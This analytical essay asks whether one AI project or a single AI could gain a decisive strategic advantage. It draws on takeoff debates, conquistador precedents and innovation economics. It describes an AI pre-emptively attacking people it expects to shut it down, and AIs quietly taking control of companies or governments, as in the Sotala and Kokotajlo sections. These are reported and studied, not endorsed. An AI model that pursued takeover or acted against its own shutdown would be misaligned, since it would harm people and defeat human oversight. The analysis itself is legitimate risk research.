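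The test also doesn't measure power. Kokotajlo, for example, argues that people could lose the ability to prevent a takeover before growth speeds up.

### Would anyone be working on the right problem?

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano said that Yudkowsky's argument really depended on the claim that no one else would be working on how to get a decisive strategic advantage, rather than on one person having a cleverer idea than everyone else. If many well-funded groups were working on it, even a very clever idea would normally put its owner only a little ahead.

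Yudkowsky thinks this is often how technology develops. Many people were spending money on transport when the Wright brothers built their airplane, and on weapons when physicists built the first reactor, but very little of that money went to either project. He expects the decisive AI to be "a weird prototype off to one side" of the main industry. He also mentions Bitcoin, which had no predecessor a year earlier with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

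Christiano answered that big jumps happen where few people are trying, and that people try harder as the stakes rise. The Wright brothers' airplane had to get much better before it mattered much, and by then many others were building airplanes. He considered the atomic bomb about the most extreme example that AI could plausibly resemble. Even so, the bomb took years to build, and the country that built it was already a major power, with roughly 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

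They also argued about AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky saw it as a clear break in the trend. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs had ended up about five years ahead of schedule, then raised this to about ten after rechecking the numbers. But he pointed out that earlier Go programs had received very little investment, so a large team could make rapid progress. The revision makes the jump look more impressive and shows how much such arguments depend on which trend one draws.

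In late 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games with perhaps a quarter of the practice its predecessors had needed. Yudkowsky thought this might falsify Christiano's view. Christiano replied that hardly anyone had been working on that problem. But he agreed that his view depends on world-changing AI coming from mainstream research, with more work going into it than language models received in 2021. He said that a major application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge his view.

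Yudkowsky also objects that people may see an opportunity and not be allowed to take it. He thinks regulation keeps many weaker AI systems from having much economic effect. An AI can't build more houses where building is illegal, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if approval takes years. On this view, the weaker systems leave many gains for a later AI that can get around the rules. Christiano expects much of the early growth to come from factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips, and thinks it unlikely that every country would prevent this. But he accepts that progress could be very sudden if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

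### How wide is a field?

Christiano's rule is that progress is jumpy in fields with few people and smooth in fields with many. One critic in the discussion that followed objected that the rule depends on where you draw the field's boundary. The Wright brothers' field was nearly empty if you count only heavier-than-air flight, but fairly crowded if you include the balloons and airships people were already building. After a sudden AI takeoff, a defender of the rule could always say that the winning technique had been its own small field.

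Another participant suggested looking at the returns of all startups, not only the winners. If startups as a group earned 100% while the rest of the economy earned 5%, investors would be overlooking huge opportunities. If they earn about 10% with the failures included, a few spectacular successes are what one would expect from risky investments. The critic replied that progress can be smooth on average and still jump in practice. A smooth average protects an investor with shares in hundreds of startups, but it offers little protection if a single success is enough to take over the world.

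Christiano's better answer is that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace. Cars were unreliable for years before they displaced horses. Observers can see the new technology improving faster and invest in it before it overtakes the old one, wherever they draw the boundary of the field. He allows that a company might put twenty person-years of work into something before announcing it, which would look like a jump to outsiders. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer and smaller compared with the whole field.

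This makes the rule more useful, because it predicts a warning period. The critic still worried that an AI might become dangerous as a laboratory prototype. Most of the warning Christiano describes comes from a technology's slow improvement as it becomes a product, but an AI that acted on its own might not need to become one.

### Secrecy makes it harder to trade

Even if one actor did get ahead, it would have to give up a lot to protect its lead. In his essay *Dreams of Autarky*, which he quoted during the 2008 debate, Hanson argues that people who imagine the future tend to underestimate how much everyone depends on everyone else. For example, they picture self-sufficient colonies in space, although hardly anyone wants to build one under the sea, where it would be easier. Advances in each part of the world depend on advances in all the others. A small isolated group can do more than it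 once could, but still far less than a small group that trades.

Trade can help a small actor catch up very quickly, but if the gains are split evenly, it can't take anyone past half the world economy. Suppose an actor with 1% of the world economy makes trades that add 1% to world output, and it splits the gain evenly with its partners. Its economy grows by 50% and everyone else's by about 0.5%. Similarly, Tesla's revenue could grow by an average of 50% a year for a decade because the company started with a tiny share of the car market. Once the actor has half the world economy, the same trades make both sides grow by 1%, so its share stops rising.

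An actor that wants to get far ahead of the rest of the world therefore needs another source of growth. If it protects its secrets by ending trade, it has to make up for everything it used to buy, while its rivals continue to trade with one another. It might lose less by trading only within a bloc of allies.

Yudkowsky doubted that technology always leads to this kind of dependence. Although sending information is extremely cheap, an ordinary computer still does most of its hard calculations on its own chips instead of sending them to distant specialists. He thought advanced manufacturing might become similarly self-contained, though only gradually. Hanson replied that more automation need not mean more local production, because different groups could automate different steps and ship the parts to each other.

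The argument from trade is strongest against a firm like UberTool, which sells almost nothing, and weaker against one that can sell what its technology does while keeping the technology. In a comment on *Total Tech Wars*, a reader predicted that AI would mostly run on its owners' servers, which would make it unusually hard to reverse-engineer. Many AI companies now sell a model's answers without giving customers a copy of the model. Such a company can earn income from trade and still keep much of the protection of secrecy. But it has to buy chips and electricity from others, and its customers keep part of the gain.

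### Whose predictions have held up

In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected emulated brains to come before other human-level AI, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI had turned out even further from Hanson's expectations than Yudkowsky himself had predicted. This counts against Hanson's view of how AI would work, but it has less bearing on whether the gains from AI would go to one competitor or to many.

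Christiano and Yudkowsky found it surprisingly hard to make bets, because both expected fairly steady progress for the next few years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that they eventually found a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Yudkowsky gave slightly higher odds than Christiano that an AI would win by 2025. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores, which is modest evidence that Yudkowsky was right about the pace. But the two companies announced their results within days of each other, which seems to fit Christiano's view better on whether one competitor gets there well before the rest.

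So far, the most capable systems have also come from the mainstream. They are large language models from heavily funded companies, and no prototype from a neglected area of the field has overtaken them. In 2021 Christiano expected investment in AI to reach hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars, and Yudkowsky was mildly skeptical. The chipmaker Nvidia alone now brings in $115.8 billion of revenue in a single quarter, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

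Christiano also made one of his clearest mistakes about Nvidia. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky asked how the company could charge about ten times what its chips cost to make if competition was supposed to eliminate such profits. Christiano guessed that the lead would not last and that rivals such as Google would reduce the markup. Five years later, Nvidia still kept more than half of its revenue as profit, $65.3 billion in that quarter, although some of the richest companies in the world had strong reasons to compete with it. Competition can evidently take much longer to erode a lead than Christiano expected, even when the opportunity is obvious. But Nvidia makes its money by selling chips to many competing AI developers, so its success has also helped keep many companies competing in AI.

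## The case that a modest lead is enough when progress is fast

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that a single project could get far enough ahead to dominate even if Christiano's picture of the future is right. He had heard Christiano describe that future as the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and people often conclude from this that no project could get such a lead. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project or one AI would be able to gain a decisive advantage in that future at 30% or more. A few months later he found a mistake in the argument, and he withdrew it in a review published in 2021, though he kept several of its parts.

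### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo begins with history, claiming that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. In chess's Elo ratings, a 400-point gap gives the stronger player about a 90% chance of winning, and he guesses that Germany in 1939 had roughly that much of an edge over the entire world of 1910. Weapons changed very quickly in this period. By 1860, he writes, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete, and he thinks something like a single new ship could have beaten a whole fleet of old ones. No country got 30 years ahead, because several great powers stayed close enough to one another to keep each other in check.

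If progress becomes 10 times as fast, three years should bring as much change as 30 years used to. At 100 times the speed, the same change should take less than four months. Leads of that length are common in technology, so a project could get a decisive advantage without a sudden takeoff, just by keeping an ordinary lead while progress sped up.

Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument, citing the Gulf War, where a technological lead of 20 to 30 years brought total dominance, according to a summary of his argument in *AGI as National Security*. He thinks even a lead of months in AI far beyond human level could be overwhelming, according to AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*.

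One of Kokotajlo's readers objected that the German army of 1939 could not have fought for long in 1910. It depended on imports, including Soviet goods that Russia could not have supplied in 1910, and its tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have overrun western Europe first and used its industry. The reader doubted that this industry could have produced enough fuel or steel.

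The objection weakens the example more than the argument, because a country that had really pulled 30 years ahead would presumably have built the refineries and steelworks it needed along the way. But the objection is a serious problem for a company that is years ahead in AI research and still buys its chips and electricity from others.

The same reader brought up the American invasion of Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The reader thought this was very close to a 30-year gap, yet the war still ended in political defeat for the United States. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure what this implied for AI. The example at least suggests that a lead big enough to win battles may not be big enough to rule the losers. A decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense requires a lead big enough to do both.

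### Public ideas and secret ones

Critics told Kokotajlo that to take over the world, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project publishes or hoards each of its discoveries, and can use its own secrets plus everything anyone has published. The project with the most usable ideas is therefore the one with the biggest secret hoard, even if it does only a small part of the world's research. If it also adds to its hoard slightly faster than its nearest competitor, its lead in ideas grows.

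A modest lead is enough only if the project can keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected research to become 10 to 100 times as fast while leaks and successful spying became only a little more common, because the people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo also thought a project could go about five years without selling its discoveries. DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

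He imagined the leading companies "going quiet" early in the takeoff. The first company would be a year ahead of the second, but leaks and sales might reduce this lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. Six months would match the 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

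The assumption about leaks is also open to doubt. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American AI companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). If he is right about both leaks and leads, a few months' lead could be overwhelming but very hard to keep. But one of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that a follower with the leader's source code might need more than 0.3 years to learn to use it well. Another expected this learning to speed up along with everything else.

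### Britain tries to keep its machines at home

Kokotajlo knew of one country, Britain, that had tried to hoard its technology in the industrial era. Between 1695 and 1799, Parliament passed a long series of laws to keep machinery and skilled workers in the country. For the cotton, steel and iron industries, the ban covered machines, their parts, and even models and plans, according to an official notice in The Gazette. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how France nevertheless employed John Holker, who was born near Manchester, to obtain English tools and samples and persuade experienced workers to move.

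The historian David Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a reader's notes on Jeremy's article. A cutler named Samuel Mearbeck wrote home from Boston in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got out of England with his tools, laughed at his answer, and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

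The ban was also expensive. In the UK Parliament's 1826 debate *Exportation of Machinery*, one speaker complained that manufacturers could not fill £20,000 worth of orders, while skilled machine makers emigrated every day to supply other countries. Parliament had let workers leave freely since 1824, and it lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

Kokotajlo's explanation is that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project, and that 30 years is a long time to keep a secret. Both points are reasonable, but a trained AI model is a computer file, so it could be easier to smuggle than a spinning machine, which had to get past customs and onto a ship. In both cases, some of the most valuable knowledge is in the heads of people who can leave.

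### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Readers attacked the claim that a project could keep its lead, but Kokotajlo thought none of them had found its real flaw. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. A *lead in ideas* is the number of useful discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks. A *clock-time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position.

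Suppose the follower gains 100 new ideas a year and the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, so the leader is one year ahead. Progress then becomes ten times as fast, and the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year. By this time the leader has doubled its number of secret ideas to 200, but the follower needs only 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, to make up the difference.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project hoards all its ideas, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

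He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. With the numbers above, the follower gained 100 ideas a year, so a 30-year lead amounted to 3,000 ideas. At ten times that speed, the leader needs to be only three years ahead, but that lead also amounts to 3,000 ideas, so the leader needs just as many secrets as before.

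The leading project can collect ideas faster than the follower, and how much faster depends on its share of the research. Suppose the leader starts with 200 secret ideas, the follower has no secrets, and nothing leaks. Both projects gain 1,000 public ideas a year.

| Share of the leader's new ideas that it finds and hoards | Secret ideas added per year | Years to reach 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 25 |
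| 30% | 429 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2.8 |

If progress were 100 times its original speed, each of these times would be a tenth as long. The table keeps the leader's share fixed, which may be too pessimistic, because in Kokotajlo's model a project with more ideas also makes discoveries faster. The assumptions that nothing leaks and that the follower has no secrets may be too optimistic.

After finding the mistake, Kokotajlo still thought one company would probably get a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. On these made-up numbers, that is plausible at the fast end of Christiano's range, where the company would need less than eight months. At the slow end, it would have to keep its secrets for six and a half years.

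Kokotajlo told a reader that his central argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", since a decisive lead becomes less likely the more widely research is spread. He still thought such a lead was probably more likely with AI than in the past. He gave no new figure to replace the 30%.

Another reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time, and Kokotajlo thought it might. He had only guessed that the necessary clock-time lead shrinks as progress speeds up, and he said it would be good to have data showing that this had happened in the past. Without such data, nobody knows whether the necessary lead is 3,000 ideas or some other number.

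### Companies and countries

To Kokotajlo's surprise, Christiano agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think the same was true of a company. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would need a large fraction of the world's spending, and by then it would be more like a coalition of states than a project.

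Christiano also doubted that a company could afford to hoard its technology, because rivals that sell theirs can spend the income on more research. Kokotajlo had relied on patient investors to fund the hoarding company, but in a fast-growing economy those investors might be poor within a few years compared with the people funding its rivals. Christiano suggested that a government could avoid this by taxing the whole economy and putting the money into a secret project, whose budget would grow along with everyone else's. This makes a decisive lead more plausible for a state or a state-backed company.

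Size also affects how long the lead has to be. One reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's figure of 30 years was based on the largest countries, which already had a substantial part of the world's resources. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year has about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match the whole. A 30-year lead might be far too short for a project that small.

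Kokotajlo replies that small groups often take control of large ones. He imagines a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism, both made more effective by AI, and perhaps through some dirty tricks, rather than by fighting a war. He usually assumes that AIs the company built or bought have already taken control of it. If this is possible, Christiano's distinction between companies and countries is less reassuring than it seems.

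### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's main evidence that a small group can do this is three early sixteenth-century campaigns, which he describes in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and defeated the Aztec empire of several million people about two years later. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

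In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that an AI wouldn't need godlike powers to take over, because it wouldn't have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks the conquistadors won with somewhat better technology and more skill and experience in strategy and diplomacy. He describes conquest as convincing people to obey you, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle, and says that about 98% of Cortés's army was native. Similarly, people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers.

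Critics said that Kokotajlo had underestimated the role of disease in such conquests. He added a caveat that they might require a time of chaos, then removed it after reading three long histories. Epidemics did not help Afonso, which is a good reason to think that disease was not the whole explanation.

Historians have a deeper objection. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), Jason Dyck reviews eight recent books and says it is misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. Local leaders formed alliances with the Spaniards for their own purposes and supplied most of the fighters. In one of the books, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of the Aztec capital as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of the region. In another, Matthew Restall argues that the Spanish conquest was never complete in the sixteenth century.

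Some of this supports Kokotajlo, who also emphasizes allies. But if tens of thousands of people joined Cortés because they wanted to bring down the Aztecs, he was leading one side in an existing conflict, and his 500 men did not overpower an empire by themselves. An AI could do something similar only if it found large groups of people who already wanted what it offered.

In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend gives Spanish technology more weight. She argues that Cortés kept his allies because they could see what Spanish horses and steel could do, and because Spanish ships could bring endless reinforcements. Seven ships arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. By the final campaign, Cortés had about 900 Spanish soldiers, many of whom had not been with him at the start. Kokotajlo's claim that the conquerors succeeded more or less without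 support from home therefore seems too strong, at least for Mexico.

Townsend traces the gap in technology to the much earlier start of full-time farming in Europe and Asia. So Mexico is poor evidence about a modest lead, since the Aztecs were far more than 30 years from building oceangoing ships or making steel. The Portuguese campaign is a better comparison because Afonso's enemies also had gunpowder and, in several battles, more cannons than he did. But he wanted to control ports and trade, which is much easier than ruling the countries behind them.

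Kokotajlo also thought the conquistadors had few failures, but one of the books Dyck reviews describes a disastrous one. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado led an expedition over the snow-covered Andes to take the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of the indigenous people he had forced to join died in the mountains. When he got across, he found that another Spaniard, Diego de Almagro, had already founded a settlement at Quito. Alvarado had the same kind of technology as Almagro but arrived too late.

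### An edge in one ability

Kokotajlo's original argument was about being ahead in technology generally. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala had already argued that an AI might need only a small edge in one crucial ability. He thinks people have focused on sudden takeoffs because an AI vastly better at everything would obviously win, and that it would be more useful to ask which abilities an AI needs and how good at them it has to be.

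Whether a modest lead is enough depends on whether attack is easier than defense. Sotala gives the example of an AI that is only moderately good at logistics and production but better at biological warfare than humanity is at defending itself. It could release deadly plagues, then build its own infrastructure with drone factories it had bought legally. One successful attack is enough, so defenders have to stop every one. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier on the advantages of attackers, but Schneier adds that society has mostly won anyway, because attackers haven't been able to do enough damage.

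An attack like this is useful to an AI only if it can rebuild afterward. An AI that destroyed civilization while it still depended on power stations run by people would destroy itself too. So an AI would have to wait until it could manage without human workers, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when that will be. But Sotala notes that an AI that expected people to shut it down might attack before it was sure it could rebuild, because it would have less to lose.

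The AI's goals also affect how capable it has to be to take over. If it wanted to make people alive today happy, it would have to take over without killing many of them, which probably takes more skill than destroying them. An AI that cared only about calculating the digits of pi wouldn't have this restriction.

Sotala's argument doesn't require the leader to be far ahead, so it doesn't identify a single winner. If a small edge over human defenses is enough, several competing AIs might have it at about the same time. The outcome could then depend less on which AI was most capable than on which was willing to attack first.

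## What the economics of innovation says about early winners

In Kokotajlo's model, a project with more ideas also finds new ones faster, so each success helps bring about the next. Economists have studied ordinary industries for decades to learn whether winning one opportunity makes a firm more or less likely to win the next. Both happen, and which is more likely depends on conditions that AI could change.

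### Why a monopolist may be slow to innovate

What economists call the *replacement effect* gives past winners less reason to innovate than outsiders have, because a winner's new profit replaces profit it already earns. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and a new process would make the product so cheaply that its owner could earn 150 a year and drive out anyone using the old process. Inventing the process would raise the monopolist's yearly profit by only 50, while a newcomer would gain the full 150.

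The idea comes from Arrow (1962), *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. It compares an industry where competing firms sell at cost and pay an inventor a royalty with one where a single firm is the only possible inventor. Arrow proved that the inventor in the competitive industry has more to gain from a cost-saving invention, whether the saving is large or small. The result may not hold for new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* describes a model in which a monopolist selling both the old product and the new one gains more from the new product than a firm that would have to compete with the old product's seller, if the new product is better.

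Arrow's monopolist can afford to be slow because nobody is about to overtake it. Most leading firms are not so safe.

### Paying to keep a rival out

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that a monopolist may pay more for a patent than a new competitor would. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but if an entrant patented a competing product, the two firms would earn 40 each. The patent is worth 40 to the entrant. The monopolist's earnings would fall by 60 if the entrant got it, so the monopolist would pay up to 60 to get it first. It would do so even if it never used the patent, because owning it keeps the entrant out.

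The monopolist wins this contest whenever one firm alone would earn more than two competitors combined, as it would here (100 against 80). One firm usually would earn more, because competitors undercut each other's prices. An early winner may therefore keep winning simply because it has more to lose. Alcoa did something similar with factories when it built new capacity before anyone else could enter.

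Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this assumes nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If patents can be sold, an entrant that is better at research will win the patent. In the example, it could then sell the patent to the monopolist for between 40 and 60. The monopoly survives but has to share its profits with the inventor. A leader in AI could likewise stay ahead by buying discoveries it was too slow to make, as long as their makers were willing to sell.

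Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that whoever spends the most on research is certain to get the patent. Reinganum's *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (1983) drops this assumption and reaches the opposite conclusion. In the example, if the entrant has only an even chance of success, blocking it saves the monopolist just 30 on average, because the entrant might have failed anyway, while success is still worth 40 to the entrant.

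A radical invention weakens the monopolist's motive further. In the earlier example, the new process earns 150 and makes the old one worthless. If somebody is certain to invent it soon, both firms have the same reason to be first, because the winner gets 150 and the loser gets nothing. But if nobody knows when the invention will come, the monopolist has a reason to take its time, because it earns 100 every year until then, while the challenger earns nothing. Bringing the invention forward by a year is therefore worth 50 to the monopolist and 150 to the challenger.

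Reinganum found that the incumbent invests less than a challenger and wins less than half the time, and concluded that "one need worry far less about persistent monopoly" than Gilbert and Newbery had suggested. In Reinganum's model with a series of inventions, each winner gains a monopoly but soon loses it to a more inventive challenger. If AI worked like this, no company would stay ahead for long.

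But in these models, earlier research doesn't make a firm better at finding the next invention. A company whose AI had just become much better at research might gain less from the next discovery than a newcomer would, but still be far more likely to make it.

### When a small lead makes the follower quit

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) study races in which experience does help. In their first model, the longer a firm has been doing research, the higher its chance of making a discovery. Two firms are identical, except that one started slightly earlier. A firm that carried on alone until it succeeded could expect to make a profit, but if both firms carry on, both should expect to lose money.

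The follower quits immediately, however small the leader's head start, even though it might have been lucky and made the discovery first. The leader will be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival, and after that the follower can't drive it out. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything.

The follower stays in the race only if it has some chance of getting ahead, which Fudenberg and colleagues call *leapfrogging*. This is possible if research happens in stages, because a follower that gets lucky in the first stage can start the second while the leader is still in the first. It is also possible if firms see what their rivals are doing only after a delay.

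In one model of hidden progress, two firms race over a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It learns of its rival's move only when the period is over. A follower one step behind may sometimes take two steps to try to catch up, since the leader might be saving money by taking only one. A follower two steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows to the cheaper pace. A bigger prize makes firms compete for longer when they are close together, but a firm two steps behind still gives up. As the delay in seeing a rival's moves gets shorter, the lead needed to end the race shrinks toward zero.

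This supports Kokotajlo's view that a modest lead can be decisive, at least within a single race. It also suggests that a company with no competitors left might slow down and save money, which would give outsiders time to respond.

However, the model is less convincing for a race between states. A firm that quits a patent race loses only the patent and what it has already spent. A government would have much more to lose by quitting if it expected a rival to use AI to dominate it, so it would probably continue at odds that would make a company give up. Several AI developers might also be able to make money at the same time, in which case none would have to drop out.

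### What happened to real pioneers

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the existing economics and management research on firms that enter a market first. It identified technology, scarce resources and switching costs as the three main sources of advantage, and Lieberman later added network effects.

They also found four advantages of arriving later. Followers can benefit from the pioneer's investments without paying for them. They can wait until they know which technology works and what customers want. A new technology may give them another way into the market. The pioneer may also be too committed to its existing practices to adapt. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, a later review by Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), added that a pioneer may acquire the wrong resources because nobody yet knows which will turn out to be valuable.

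Early studies made pioneers look better than they were, partly because the data left out pioneers that had failed. In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced the histories of markets and found that nearly half of the pioneers had failed and that researchers had often mistaken successful followers for pioneers. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes this study and several later ones. In 1997 Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon found that studies were far more likely to favor pioneers if they measured success by market share. When they excluded the market-share studies and others with doubtful designs, they found no evidence of an advantage. In 2003 William Boulding and Markus Christen found that being first reduced long-run profits on average.

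Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in 2005 that pioneers do best when both the market and its technology change slowly. Consistent with this, a later study of European mobile phone companies found that pioneers of second-generation networks had higher market shares and profits than their rivals, but lost both advantages when the third generation arrived.

This seems to count against the claim that faster progress makes a small lead more valuable, because AI is changing very quickly and so looks like a field in which pioneers should do badly. But the mobile companies didn't use their second-generation networks to invent the third generation. If the leading AI developer used its current system to invent the next one, rapid change could strengthen its position.

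It is also difficult to tell whether pioneers gained from being first or from strengths they already had, because a 1992 study found that they tend to be different kinds of companies from followers. This distinction matters a lot when applying these studies to most theories of an AI takeover. Bostrom's leader would win mainly because it was much more capable than everyone else, an advantage that an ordinary company would not have just because it arrived early.

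### How much innovators keep

Even a successful innovator usually keeps only a small part of what its innovation is worth to society. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers.

Nordhaus inferred this from profits and productivity. Suppose a company finds a way to make something for $8 that used to cost $10. If nobody can copy the method, the company can keep charging about $10 and take the $2 saving as profit. If everyone can copy it, competition pushes the price down to $8 and customers get the saving. If innovators generally kept a large share of such savings, profits would rise noticeably when productivity grew. Using figures for American businesses outside farming, Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 7% of the gain at first.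 He judged that this extra profit then faded by about 20% a year, so roughly half was gone after three years. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

These figures are averages, so they don't rule out an exceptional company that keeps far more. Even a small share of an enormous gain can be a lot of money. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) puts the world economy at $100 trillion. If AI doubled that and one company kept 2% of the increase, it would receive $2 trillion a year. But that would be only 1% of the enlarged world economy, so others would still have the means to resist the company.

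### Competition among AI developers

Korinek and Vipra ask whether one company is likely to dominate the market for large AI models. In September 2023, when they circulated their first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had joined the leaders within 17 months of its founding, and observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. OpenAI had lost much of its technical lead but still had by far the most users.

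Korinek and Vipra think such fierce competition may not last. Online platforms such as social networks also went through years of competition and heavy losses before one or a few companies took over each market. AI models have some of the same features. They cost a great deal to develop and relatively little to run, and one model can do many kinds of work. Spending on computing power for the leading models was growing about threefold each year, so a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer developers. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra do not know whether it will grow faster than the spending.

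Other features of AI models make a single winner less likely. People gain little from using the same chatbot as their friends, whereas a social network is almost useless if their friends aren't on it. User data helps improve the models but isn't the main source of progress.

The most worrying mechanism in Korinek and Vipra's paper is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, which older models of innovation lack. They think it could eventually give the leading developer a large monopoly, provided that recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, doesn't rise too quickly. To prevent such a monopoly, they suggest requiring developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools.

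More recent figures still show plenty of competition between companies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Based on use of leading AI models in July 2026, the index was about 1,150, and no company had a share above 19%. Based on the number of leading models each developer released in 2025, it was only about 490.

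The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models. People who choose such a service probably switch models more readily than most users, so the whole market may be more concentrated than this figure suggests. The count of releases treats every leading model as equal, even if one is much more capable than the others.

Concentration is much higher when Akimitsu groups developers by country. The concentration index then rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, because almost all the leading models now come from the United States or China. This is consistent with Christiano's view that a state is more likely to pull ahead than a company. But neither country dominates the other on this measure, as Chinese organizations released 48% of the leading models in 2025 and American ones 41%.

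The suppliers of AI developers face even less competition. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Any developer trying to take every opportunity for itself would depend on these companies unless it could replace them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a consensus that the market for general-purpose AI is highly concentrated. It points out that few companies can afford to train the models and that everyone else depends on large technology companies for chips and cloud services. Akimitsu also finds high concentration in chips, but a low concentration score for cloud services. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since a dozen companies can compete for customers even when hardly anyone else can afford to enter the market.

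Customers may also stay with a model because they have learned how to use it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyzes a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users. As people use the product, the company gets better at adapting that particular model, so switching to a competitor becomes less attractive. If the developer is open about how its model works, the model becomes cheaper to adapt, but rival models can also become easier to use. The first developer's advantage therefore depends on how much of what its customers have learned would carry over to another model.

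*AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI could increase concentration in some industries while helping new firms challenge the leaders in others. The evidence so far fits this reasonably well and gives little support to the idea that an early lead in selling AI automatically becomes permanent. It is less informative about a developer that stops selling its best system.

### If the innovator hoards

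Most of these findings assume that innovators sell or patent what they discover. Nordhaus's 2% is low because competition passes the gains on to customers through lower prices. A company that used a discovery only for itself, for example to trade shares or to speed up its own research, might keep nearly all the gains. But the total would often be smaller because, as Arrow notes, the owner of a piece of information may not be able to use it as effectively as others could. A company that kept a better battery to itself would have to build its own cars, phones and power stations to get the full benefit. An AI that could do the work of many different experts would face less of this problem, but it would still need the factories.

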